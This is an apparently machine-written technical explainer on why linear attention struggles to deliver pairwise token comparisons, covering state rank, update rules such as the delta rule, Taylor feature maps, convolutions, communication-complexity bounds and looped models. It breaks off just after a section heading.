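# Why linear attention is limited in comparing pairs of tokens, and how far repeating its layers makes up for it

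## What is a sequence mixer, and what does it mean to compare two tokens?

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token has a hidden vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network updates these vectors layer by layer, then uses the one at the last position to predict the next token. A sequence mixer is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The usual mixer is attention, which scores each token against every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Linear attention is a substitute that reads the earlier tokens through a fixed-size summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

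The saving may have a drawback. According to a short passage in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), linear mixers "are limited in the number of comparisons that can be made", but a model that repeats its layers can keep making comparisons until it has made all it needs. To judge that claim, we need to define "comparison", because researchers use the word for two different things, and linear attention does one of them easily.

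### Inside a block

The Transformer, the design that most large language models follow, is a stack of blocks. Write $h$ for the hidden vectors of the whole sequence, one row per token. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, write a block as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Mixer}(h), \qquad F(h) = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h').$$

Both steps add their output to the existing vectors, so a block revises its input. FFN stands for feed-forward network, here two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, applies the same FFN to each position separately, so no information passes between tokens. The FFN expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, then reduces it to 512 again. *Hydra* (Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) calls this part the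 channel mixer because it mixes the entries ("channels") of a single vector, and *BatchParScale* (2026) still makes the same distinction between mixing within a vector and mixing across tokens.

Suppose the right output at token 900 depends on whether token 12 is the same word. An FFN can test two words for equality once information about both is in one vector, but only the mixer can bring that information together.

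### Full attention and its scores

Full attention starts by multiplying each hidden vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for position $t$. Roughly, the key is a label, the value is the content filed under it, and the query is the label to look up. The output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}.$$

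The score for the pair $(t, i)$ is the dot product $q_t^\top k_i$, which is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the queries and keys, keeps the scores in a range where training works. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive weights that sum to one, so $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values. The restriction $i \le t$ is the causal mask, which prevents a position from using later tokens.

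A sequence of $n$ tokens has $n$ queries and $n$ keys, hence $n^2$ scores. The causal mask removes nearly half of them, leaving $n(n+1)/2$, but the number still grows quadratically, so doubling the length of the text gives about four times as many scores. When the model generates text, it must also keep every earlier key and value, since later queries may use them. Vaswani and colleagues run eight such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with width 64, and join the results. The formulas in this section describe a single head.

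### From full to linear attention

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, arrived at linear attention by identifying the exponential as the part of the formula that makes computation quadratic in sequence length. The exponential takes the whole dot product as its input, so the model must first compute $q_t^\top k_i$ for each pair of tokens.

Their first step is to replace the exponential with a general similarity function, $\mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)$, which need only be non-negative. Next they pick a similarity that splits into a part for the query and a part for the key, $\mathrm{sim}(q, k) = \phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$. The function $\phi$ is the feature map: it transforms each query and each key on its own, before they meet. (Theirs applies $\mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$ to each entry, a smooth function that is always positive.) The output is now

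$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \left(\phi(q_t)^\top \phi(k_i)\right) v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \phi(q_t)^\top \phi(k_i)}.$$

Since $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term of the sum over $i$, it can move outside. What stays inside involves only keys and values:

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top, \qquad z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i), \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t^\top \phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}.$$

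In matrix form without the mask, this replaces $(QK^\top)V$ with $Q(K^\top V)$. The two products are equal, but $QK^\top$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, while $K^\top V$ is only key width by value width.

Both sums grow by one term per token, so the model can keep them as running totals. Most recent work also drops the feature map and the denominator, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Linear Attention*, note, and then the whole mixer fits on one line:

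$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t.$$

Each token writes to the state, the matrix $S_t$, by adding the product of its key and value, and reads from the state by multiplying it by the token's query. In Guo and colleagues' bucket analogy, full attention gives every past token its own bucket, while linear attention puts the entire past into one.

The swap changes the function, because a feature map that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many dimensions. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) expands the exponential as a power series, in which linear attention is the first-order term. Linear attention therefore lacks the higher-order terms, which combine several entries of the query and key at once. Without them, strong matches stand out less. With scaled scores of 5 and 1, the exponential gives the better match about 55 times the weight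 of the other, compared with 5 times without the exponential.

For 10,000 tokens and one head whose keys and values are each 64 numbers wide, full attention computes 100 million scores. Each score takes 64 multiply-and-add operations to compute and another 64 to apply to a value, for a total of 12.8 billion. Linear attention uses 64 × 64 operations per token for writing and the same number for reading, for a total of about 82 million, or roughly 156 times fewer.

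| One head, width 64, 10,000 tokens | Full attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds | 12.8 billion | 82 million |
| Numbers kept for later tokens | 1.28 million | 4,096 |

Full attention takes $n/d$ times as many operations as linear attention, which is about 156 times here, or about 78 if the full-attention code skips the pairs that the mask removes. This ratio grows with the length of the text, so linear attention has no advantage on short texts. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) pointed out that attention took fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the sequence had fewer tokens than its vectors had dimensions, as was the case for most sentences in machine translation at the time.

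### Different rules for updating the same state

Plain linear attention updates its matrix state only by adding to it. Later designs mostly keep a state of the same shape but change how a token updates it. To see the differences, suppose the values are single numbers and there are two keys, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Storing 3 under A and 5 under B gives the state (3, 5), and reading it with the query (0, 1) returns 5. Now a new token arrives with key A and value 7. In the last two formulas, $r_t = S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is what the state returns for the new key before the update, here 3.

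| Update rule | Formula | State after the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | (10, 5) |
| Decay, with $\alpha_t = 0.5$ | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | (8.5, 2.5) |
| Delta rule, with $\beta_t = 1$ | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - r_t)^\top$ | (7, 5) |
| Gated DeltaNet, with both | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - \alpha_t r_t)^\top$ | (7, 2.5) |

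Decay, also called gating or forgetting, shrinks the whole state before each write, so old entries fade whether or not anything has replaced them. The decay factor $\alpha_t$ is a constant in the simplest version. In most current models, the network computes it from the token it is reading, so it can, for example, clear the memory when the subject changes and keep it otherwise.

The delta rule is more targeted. It looks up the value that the state currently returns for the new key, subtracts it, and writes the new value in its place. The number $\beta_t$ sets how complete the replacement is, from 0 (leave the entry alone) to 1 (overwrite it). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) notes that this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, so the state is in effect a small linear model trained on each token as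 it arrives.

Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay. Kimi Delta Attention later refined it by giving each entry of the key its own decay rate. Gated DeltaNet-2, another refinement, uses separate gates for erasing and writing, both of which the older rules control with the single number $\beta_t$.

State-space models come from the mathematics of systems that change continuously over time. Their recurrence is $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with output $y_t = C_t^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the memory of the recurrence, not a token's hidden vector. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that when $A_t$ is a single number times the identity matrix, this is linear attention with decay, with $B_t$ as the key, $x_t$ as the value and $C_t$ as the query. Their model Mamba-2 therefore belongs in the decay row of the table. Its successor Mamba-3 writes to its state in a more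 elaborate way but, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues observe, still does not subtract what the state already holds.

Sliding-window attention also runs in linear time. It keeps the softmax but scores each token against only the last $w$ tokens, so its memory holds those tokens in full and no older ones.

### Two meanings of "comparing"

The literature looks contradictory on whether linear attention compares pairs of tokens at all. Dao and Gu trace the quadratic scaling of attention to the "pairwise comparisons" that come from writing out $QK^\top$. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) write in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* that the reordered product "removes the pairwise interactions". Yet Hwang and colleagues describe linear attention, like full attention, as an $n \times n$ matrix acting on the sequence. The entry of that matrix for positions $i$ and $j$ is $q_i^\top k_j$, so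 every pair has a score.

All three are describing the same algebra. Multiply out the one-line version of linear attention and the result is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i.$$

In linear attention, every earlier token contributes to the output in proportion to its score against the current query. The model doesn't have to compute these scores individually, but its output is exactly what it would be if it did. Training code does compute some of them, because graphics processors are good at dense matrix products. It splits the sequence into chunks, computes all the scores within each chunk, and uses the state only to connect one chunk to the next, which leaves the outputs unchanged. So if comparing two tokens means scoring the pair, linear attention implicitly compares each token with every earlier one.

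The other meaning is more demanding. It asks whether position $t$ receives a result that depends on one particular pair, in a form that the FFN can then use. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, give a clean example, a task they call Match2. The input is a list of whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a modulus $M$, and each position must report whether the list contains a partner for it:

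$$\mathrm{Match2}(X)_i = 1 \text{ if some } j \text{ has } x_i + x_j \equiv 0 \pmod M, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $M = 10$ and the list 3, 4, 7, 2, the correct output is 1, 0, 1, 0, because 3 and 7 add up to 10 and no other pair does. If we replace the 7 with an 8, the correct output becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Changing one token changes the correct output at two other positions, the first and the last, so the model has to check at each position whether the change affects the output there.

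Sanford and colleagues prove that a single head of full attention, with an FFN before and after it, can compute Match2 with a narrow embedding. This is plausible because softmax exponentiates the scores, so a true partner that scores well above the rest can dominate the average, and every position can pick out a different token this way. Full attention still has limits. Each head delivers only one vector to each position, and Sanford and colleagues also prove that a head that must average $q$ freely chosen tokens needs an embedding width of roughly $q$. A single layer cannot compute Match3, the same task with triples, unless its width or number of heads grows as a power of the sequence length.

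In linear attention, each position also gets one vector per head, but everything in that vector has come through the shared state, which has limited capacity. In an experiment in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), plain linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 stored associations. The limit therefore affects what can be delivered to each position. From here on, "pairwise comparison" means a computation whose delivered result depends jointly on two particular tokens.

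### Two kinds of recurrence

Linear attention is already a recurrent network along the sequence, because the state $S_t$ at each token depends on the previous state $S_{t-1}$. Katharopoulos and colleagues specified that this recurrence is "with respect to time and not depth". The proposal to add recurrence to linear attention refers to recurrence over depth, which means repeating layers.

They were distinguishing it from the model that Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues proposed in *Universal Transformers* (2018). That model applies one block to the whole sequence, then repeatedly applies the same block, with the same weights, to the result. Each repetition revises the vector at every position, and the number of repetitions need not depend on the length of the text. This is recurrence in depth. *Turbo Connection* (2026) labels it "per token", in the sense that every token goes through every repetition,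 but tokens still exchange information because the mixer runs each time.

A looped model is one that applies the same block of layers several times before giving its output. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, with $N$ layers and $T$ repetitions,

$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{Emb}(x), \qquad h^{(\tau)} = (F_N \circ \cdots \circ F_1)(h^{(\tau-1)}) \quad \text{for } \tau = 1, \dots, T,$$

where $\mathrm{Emb}$ turns the tokens $x$ into their initial vectors and a final step turns $h^{(T)}$ into predictions. Many looped models keep some layers outside the loop. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) defines the general form as $s$ initial layers, $r$ layers that repeat, and $t$ final ones. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* has two, four and two of these, so with 32 repetitions it is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep while storing the weights of eight. It also feeds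 the embedded input back in at every repetition, which keeps the process stable.

A pass is one application of one mixer to the whole sequence. A looped model with $N$ layers and $T$ repetitions makes $N \times T$ passes, as does an ordinary stack of $N \times T$ different layers. Compared with that stack, looping reduces the number of weights but not the computation.

When the mixer inside the loop is linear attention, the model has both kinds of recurrence. Within a pass, the model updates the state at each token, from the first to the last. The next pass starts with an empty state of the same size and receives only the hidden vectors from the previous pass. Those vectors have changed, so the queries, keys and values computed from them can be different too.

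## Why does a fixed-size summary blur the comparisons?

Linear attention multiplies each earlier token's value by a score and adds up the results. The rest of the network receives only the total. This works if the wrong tokens' scores are near zero, but they cannot all be near zero when the state is small. A state of two numbers is enough to show why.

### Three values in two numbers

If three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1, 2 and 3, plain linear attention multiplies each key by its value and adds the products to get the state (2.8, 4.4). A later token that looks up the third key gets 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.2 instead of the third token's value, 3.

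The extra 2.2 comes from the other two tokens. The third key scores 0.6 against the first key and 0.8 against the second, so the read is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 1 × 3. Researchers call this leakage "interference". Dividing by the sum of the scores, as the original version of linear attention does, gives 2.17, which is also wrong.

A better way of filling the state would not fix this, because no state returns all three values correctly. A state $(a, b)$ returns $a$ for the first key, $b$ for the second and $0.6a + 0.8b$ for the third. Only (1, 2) is correct for the first two keys, and it returns 2.2 for the third instead of 3. The state with the smallest total squared error, (1.24, 2.32), returns slightly wrong values for all three.

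Interference disappears only when the keys are orthogonal (every pair has a dot product of zero), and a space of width $r$ can hold at most $r$ such keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* made this argument in 2021, and the results of its capacity test fit this argument well. When feature maps expanded the 64-entry keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries, errors began as the number of stored pairs approached the expanded width.

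Past that point the blur grows gradually. Two random keys of length one and width 64 typically have a dot product of about 0.125, positive or negative. If 64 such tokens carry values of equal size and random sign, the leakage is about as large as the value the model is retrieving. With 1,000 tokens it is about four times as large.

Full attention does much better with the same three keys. If the scores are multiplied by 20, the third query's scores are 12, 16 and 20. Exponentiation then gives the third token 55 times the weight of the second and about 3,000 times the weight of the first, so the weighted average is 2.98. In linear attention, multiplying the scores by 20 only makes the output 20 times larger, or leaves it unchanged if the model divides by the sum of the scores.

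Like full attention, linear attention gives the right token the highest score, 1 against 0.8 and 0.6, so narrow keys are not the problem in themselves. Full attention widens the gaps between the scores before it adds up the values, whereas linear attention adds them up while the scores are still this close together, and no later step can separate the total into individual values.

### The rank of the score matrix

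The general version of the example uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows that are not weighted sums of other rows. Here are the scores of the three keys when each also serves as a query:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so the rank is 2, the width of the keys. More generally, if the feature map produces vectors of width $r$, the $n \times n$ score matrix $\phi(Q)\phi(K)^\top$ has rank at most $r$, as *MHLA* (2026) notes for linear attention without a mask. For each of $n$ different tokens to match only itself, the matrix would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which would give it rank $n$.

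The causal mask complicates this because setting the scores of later tokens to zero can raise the rank. If every key and query is the single number 1, the unmasked matrix is all ones and has rank 1. The masked matrix has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so it has rank $n$. Each position's total differs from the previous one by the newest token, so the totals together determine every token.

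The fixed-size state still limits comparisons with tokens far back. For any point in the sequence, the scores between later tokens and earlier ones form a block of the matrix with rank at most $r$, because information from the earlier tokens reaches the later ones only through the state. Dao and Gu prove that every block on or below the diagonal has this property, which makes the matrix semiseparable. With 10,000 tokens and a width of 64, the second half of the text has 25 million scores against the first half, but at most 64 of that block's 5,000 rows are linearly independent.

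The bound therefore concerns how many separate items the mixer must hold at one time. If each name in a text recurs within a few words and then never again, a small state can handle any number of names, provided it discards the old ones. A contract that defines 300 terms on its first page and uses them throughout is much harder.

### How the exponential escapes

Full attention computes its scores from keys of the same width, so it may seem that the same bound should apply to it. What makes the difference is the exponential's power series, in which linear attention is only the first-order term. With $s$ for the score $q^\top k$, the series is

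$$\exp(s) = 1 + s + \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{s^3}{6} + \cdots$$

Each power is itself a dot product between longer vectors. For keys with two entries,

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)^2 = q_1^2k_1^2 + 2\,q_1q_2\,k_1k_2 + q_2^2k_2^2,$$

which is the dot product of $(q_1^2, \sqrt2\, q_1q_2, q_2^2)$ with the same function of $k$. A mixer that uses squared scores is thus still linear attention, with three features where there were two.

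That one extra feature is enough for the example. The three keys become (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.36, 0.68, 0.64), and the third is no longer a weighted sum of the others because only it has a nonzero middle entry. A state of three numbers, about (1, 2.003, 2), now returns all three values correctly. Simple addition doesn't produce that state, but it leaks less when the overlaps are raised to a higher power. At the twentieth power, the overlap of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.01, and the read for the third key is 3.02.

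*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* uses the whole Taylor series of the exponential to rewrite the numerator of softmax attention as an infinite sum of recurrences, in which the $n$-th recurrence has weight $1/n!$ and a state with $d^n$ rows. Softmax includes all of these recurrences, so no finite width limits the rank of its scores. For $m$ different keys that also serve as queries, the matrix of exponentials has rank $m$, however few dimensions the keys have.

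Full attention stores the keys and values themselves instead of building these states. But full rank does not guarantee a sharp result. In the capacity test described above, softmax attention with 64-entry keys also had trouble converging fully on more than 500 pairs.

### What a longer series costs

An obvious compromise is to keep the first few powers and drop the rest. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, did this in a model called Based. Its feature map satisfies

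$$\phi(q)^\top\phi(k) = 1 + q^\top k + \frac{(q^\top k)^2}{2}.$$

This is called a Taylor feature map, after the Taylor series of the exponential. Keys with 64 entries produce 2,145 distinct features, so a head whose values also have 64 entries would have a state of about 137,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for plain linear attention. The Based model therefore shrinks its queries and keys to 16 entries, which gives 153 features and a state of just under 10,000 numbers.

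Arora and colleagues also tried other key widths, in models of about 360 million parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, improved only slowly as the state grew:

| Key width | Distinct features | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 8.77 |
| 16 | 153 | 8.65 |
| 24 | 325 | 8.58 |
| 32 | 561 | 8.56 |

All four models also have softmax attention over a sliding window of 64 tokens. Arora and colleagues added it because they suspected that linear attention "lacks the precision" for comparing nearby tokens. Without the window, the model with 16-entry keys had a perplexity of 8.91.

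Higher powers need many more features. For 16-entry keys, *Expanding Attention* (Huang, 2026) gives the counts as 1, 16, 136, 816, 3,876 and 15,504 for the zeroth through fifth powers. With 64-entry keys, keeping all the terms up to the fifth power takes 1.4 gigabytes of memory per head.

A more optimistic account comes from Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*. They describe self-attention as computable to any precision at a constant cost per token, and give the exact state size for $P$ terms:

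$$(d_V + 1)\binom{d_K + P - 1}{P - 1},$$

where $d_K$ and $d_V$ are the widths of the keys and values. In their tests, four terms reproduced ordinary attention with errors of about the size of 16-bit rounding. At width 64 that state has 3.1 million numbers, so it saves memory only once the text is longer than about 24,000 tokens.

The series needs more terms when the scores are larger, and picking out one token requires a large score. Suppose one token out of 10,000 has a scaled score of 10 and the rest score 0. Softmax gives that token 69% of the weight. The first four terms of the series add up to only 228, while the true exponential is about 22,000, so they give the token just 2%. The approximation gets worse for longer texts because the score a match needs to stand out grows with the logarithm of the length.

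Huang's measurements on random vectors show the same dependence. With queries and keys scaled so that no score exceeded about 0.5, each extra term cut the error by a factor of roughly 7 to 26. Without that scaling, the scores reached 5.57, and going from five terms to six raised the error from 0.11 to 0.14. But scores between −0.5 and 0.5 can't give one token more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the short series is most accurate when attention is close to a plain average and isn't matching tokens precisely.

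A model could learn to use the truncated series with larger scores, without copying softmax, and a 2,145-feature state has a much higher rank limit than a 64-feature one. But the model cannot reproduce softmax's behavior with a small state. *LoLA* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the exponential's singular values, which measure how much each extra dimension contributes. Even for simple data, these values shrink slowly, so modest accuracy may already take a large state. When *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* trained language models with longer and longer series, the difference from softmax became negligible with powers up to the tenth.

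### Using the same state better

Most recent designs keep the width the same and improve the update rule. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) connects both approaches to older work on associative memories. Memories that used simple addition had a low capacity, which researchers raised with either polynomial and exponential similarity functions or the delta rule.

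In the table, each rule processes the three tokens in order. The correct answers are 1, 2 and 3.

| Method | Final state | Returned for the three keys |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (2.8, 4.4) | 2.80, 4.40, 5.20 |
| Decay, halving the state before each write | (2.05, 3.4) | 2.05, 3.40, 3.95 |
| Delta rule, full overwrite | (1.48, 2.64) | 1.48, 2.64, 3.00 |
| Best possible two-number state | (1.24, 2.32) | 1.24, 2.32, 2.60 |
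| Full attention, scores × 20 | all keys and values | 1.00, 2.02, 2.98 |

Decay reduces the leakage, but it also weakens information that a later token may need. The delta rule does better. Before the third write, the state is (1, 2) and returns 2.2 for the new key, so the rule adds only the missing 0.8. The newest value then comes out exactly right, but the older two shift by about half a unit, because any write under (0.6, 0.8) also changes what the state returns for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

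The delta rule also handles repetition. If a text states the same fact twice, plain addition stores it at double strength. Under the delta rule, the second statement requires no correction, so the state doesn't change, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes in its review of the method.

These advantages carry over to real text. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* trained small language models on Wikipedia articles, with 16-entry keys and 256 tokens of context, far more tokens than the state could keep apart. Switching from addition to the delta rule lowered test perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5. A Transformer with full attention reached 34.1, so the delta rule closed two thirds of the gap. In a larger pair of models, it closed somewhat less than half. When the state was not reset between stretches of text, the additive model failed, with a perplexity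 above 260, while the delta-rule model reached 29.4.

None of this removes the rank bound. All of these rules have the form $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t v_t^\top$, where $A_t$ is an $r \times r$ matrix that says what happens to the old state. For plain addition $A_t$ is the identity, and for decay it is $\alpha_t I$. For the delta rule it is $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, and Gated DeltaNet multiplies that by $\alpha_t$. The score that a later position $j$ gives to an earlier position $i$ is then

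$$q_j^\top A_j A_{j-1} \cdots A_{i+1}\, b_i.$$

Cutting this product at any point between $i$ and $j$ gives a row of $r$ numbers from the later tokens on the left and a column of $r$ numbers from the earlier tokens on the right. The block of scores is therefore a product of two matrices with inner dimension $r$, so its rank is at most $r$. Dao and Gu prove the bound this way, with no condition on the matrices $A_t$.

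The state has a similar limit. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves that after $t$ tokens a $d \times d$ state has rank at most the smaller of $t$ and $d$, under both plain addition and the delta rule. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) found that trained models' states have low effective rank, below this limit. That would leave room for better training or update rules to help before the limit matters.

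The delta rule does not enlarge the state, but it does help a model keep track of things whose order matters, because its erasures do not commute. Erasing under one key and then under an overlapping one leaves a different state from erasing in the opposite order. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) sorts linear recurrences by whether one fixed change of coordinates turns every update into separate scalings of the state's entries. Such a change exists for Mamba-2 and many other models with decay, but generally not for DeltaNet, because updates that only scale entries would give the same result in any order.

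### Convolutions and fixed distances

Another family of fast mixers runs into a different restriction. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of earlier tokens, where the weights depend only on how far back each token is:

$$y_i = \sum_j h_j \odot u_{i-j}.$$

Here $u$ holds the token vectors, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the filter $h$ is a set of weights fixed by training. Gated convolution models, such as Hyena and H3, multiply this sum by a function of the current token, which lets them compare that token with the filter's output.

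To compare a token with the one ten places back, the filter needs a weight at distance 10, and it then compares all tokens ten places apart in every text. But in language the distance between matching words varies. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one phrase recurs after 10 tokens and another after 9. A filter with weights at all distances would reach every match, but it would also mix all the tokens together regardless of their content. The model can assign different distances to different entries of the vector, but then it needs more entries as texts get longer. Trained gated convolutions appeared to do something like this, handling only some of the distances.

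Linear attention avoids this difficulty because $q^\top k$ depends on what the two tokens contain, not on how far apart they are. A convolution can gain the same flexibility if its filter depends on the input. Arora and colleagues describe a filter that has a spike at distance $j$ when matching tokens are $j$ positions apart. They prove that a constant number of layers is then enough for recall, with the number of parameters growing in proportion to the number of distinct distances. But the model must already have compared the tokens to know where to put the spikes. These filters are also hard to build without letting information from later tokens reach earlier ones.

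### Can't linear attention approximate any function?

A theorem in *Sumformer* (Alberti, Dern and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict all this. It shows that Performer, a form of linear attention with a randomized feature map, can approximate as closely as desired every continuous function from sequences to sequences, on a bounded range of inputs, for which reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. This covers Match2, the task of reporting, for each number in a list, whether any other number is its partner. Reordering the list reorders the answers in the same way, and because the inputs are whole numbers, a continuous function can agree with Match2 on all of them.

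The proof makes no use of the mixer's ability to compare. It sets all queries and keys to the same constant, so that every score is equal and each position receives the same total,

$$\Sigma = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi(x_k).$$

A feed-forward network first computes $\phi$ for each token, and a second one then computes the answer at position $i$ from $x_i$ and $\Sigma$. This $\phi$ is much more general than the feature maps above. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes this as replacing pairwise attention with a global sum.

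A sum can hold everything about the input if it has enough entries. Suppose the tokens are two unknown numbers, and the sum has one entry showing that they add up to 7 and another showing that their squares add up to 25. The numbers must be 3 and 4. Recovering three numbers would also require the sum of their cubes, and recovering $n$ numbers requires $n$ sums of powers.

This is where the width comes in. For sequences of $n$ tokens with $d$ entries each, the proof uses

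$$\binom{n+d}{d} - 1$$

sums. With one entry per token that is $n$, so computing a total of width $n$ from $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ operations, and the saving over full attention is gone. With 1,000 tokens of four entries each, it is about 42 billion. Alberti and colleagues call this a significant limitation of the proof, and point out that the cost of the computation grows along with the width.

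They also give a proof in which the total is a single number. It divides the range of inputs into small cells and assigns a different number to every possible collection of cells. The number of feed-forward layers required then grows exponentially with the length and the token width. The total must also be extremely precise. For 1,000 tokens with four entries each, and only ten possible levels per entry, it would need about 4,800 bits, while computers usually store such numbers in 16 or 32.

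The theorem and the rank bound are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. The theorem fixes the text length first, then allows as much width or precision as that length requires. A real model has a fixed width and precision, while its texts can get longer. But the theorem does show that low rank alone does not prove that a model will fail at a task, because feed-forward layers can sometimes decode a blurred total. A proof of impossibility therefore has to count the bits that the state can hold.

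## Which limits are proved, and which proofs still stand?

Researchers have proved limits on linear-time mixers in two ways. Information proofs count how many bits can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. They need no unproved assumption, and they establish the limits for a single pass of linear attention. Time proofs count how many operations any method would need. They covered a much wider class, every model that runs in less than quadratic time, but they assumed a conjecture that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

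### Cutting the sequence in two

Suppose a model reads a list of $N$ names, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and is then asked for the number that goes with one of the names. This task, associative recall with one-bit values, can be turned into a two-person game. Alice sees the list, Bob sees only the question, and Alice may send Bob one message. In communication complexity, the field that studies such games, this one is called INDEX. Alice has $N$ bits, and Bob wants the bit at a position that Alice doesn't know.

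Alice and Bob can use any recurrent mixer to play the game. Both have a copy of the model. Alice runs hers over the list and sends Bob the resulting $b$-bit state as her message. Bob loads the state into his copy, feeds in the question and reads off the answer.

The message needs at least $N$ bits for Bob to be right every time. With three names there are eight possible lists, but a two-bit state has only four values, so at least two lists produce the same state. Those lists differ on at least one name. When asked about that name, Bob gives the same answer for both lists, so he is wrong for one of them.

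Alice's message must grow in proportion to $N$ even if the players make random choices and sometimes fail. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) uses this fact to derive its lower bounds for recurrent models from games like this. If Bob has to be right 90% of the time, the information-theoretic minimum is about $0.53N$ bits.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model computes its state, so it holds for plain addition, decay, the delta rule and any other update rule, with feed-forward layers of any size before and after. For sliding-window attention, the message is the last $w$ tokens. The argument assumes finite precision, because one real number with unlimited digits could store the whole list. It also assumes that the list comes before the question. If the name comes first, the model can ignore every entry but one, and a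 tiny state is enough.

For real models, the bit limit is loose. A 64 × 64 state of 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. If each value is one of 50,000 words, which takes 15.6 bits, one head could hold at most about 4,200 associations. Plain linear attention breaks down much earlier, at around 64, because the associations interfere with each other. So the bit limit applies to every design, but it is a poor guide to where a particular design will fail.

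To recall any item from a list of $n$ one-bit values, the state needs about $n$ bits. Linear attention updates its whole state at every token, so with 16-bit numbers it needs at least $n/16$ operations per token, or $n^2/16$ for the text. A linear-attention layer large enough to solve the test in one pass therefore also needs quadratic computation. A hash table avoids this because each lookup touches only a few entries.

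### Copying, and a task that only looks similar

Copying a string requires recalling all of it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a fixed-size state limits a model's ability to do this, while a two-layer Transformer can copy strings of exponential length.

The counting is even simpler than it was for recall. Once the model has read the string and starts writing, its only new input is its own output, so everything it writes follows from the state. A state of $b$ bits can therefore lead to at most $2^b$ different outputs. There are $26^L$ strings of $L$ letters, so the fraction of strings that the model copies correctly is at most

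$$\frac{2^b}{26^L}.$$

For the 65,536-bit state, this limit takes effect at about 13,900 letters, and the share of strings that can come out right then drops sharply. At 14,000 letters, it is below one in $10^{80}$. English prose carries much less information per letter than these random strings, so a model that compressed it well could fit a longer passage into the same state.

Checking whether the second half of a text repeats the first half is much easier, even though a single changed letter makes the answer "no". According to *Separations*, a method that never fails needs a number of bits proportional to $N$, but a randomized method needs only about $\log N$. One such method treats each half as a long binary number and keeps only the remainder after division by a randomly chosen prime, and a recurrent model can update this remainder as it reads. If two 1,000-bit strings differ, a random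 prime below ten million gives them the same remainder less than 0.2% of the time, and the remainder fits in 24 bits.

So the state has to be large when later tokens may depend on any part of the earlier text, not merely because a result depends on all of it.

### Finding a partner in a list

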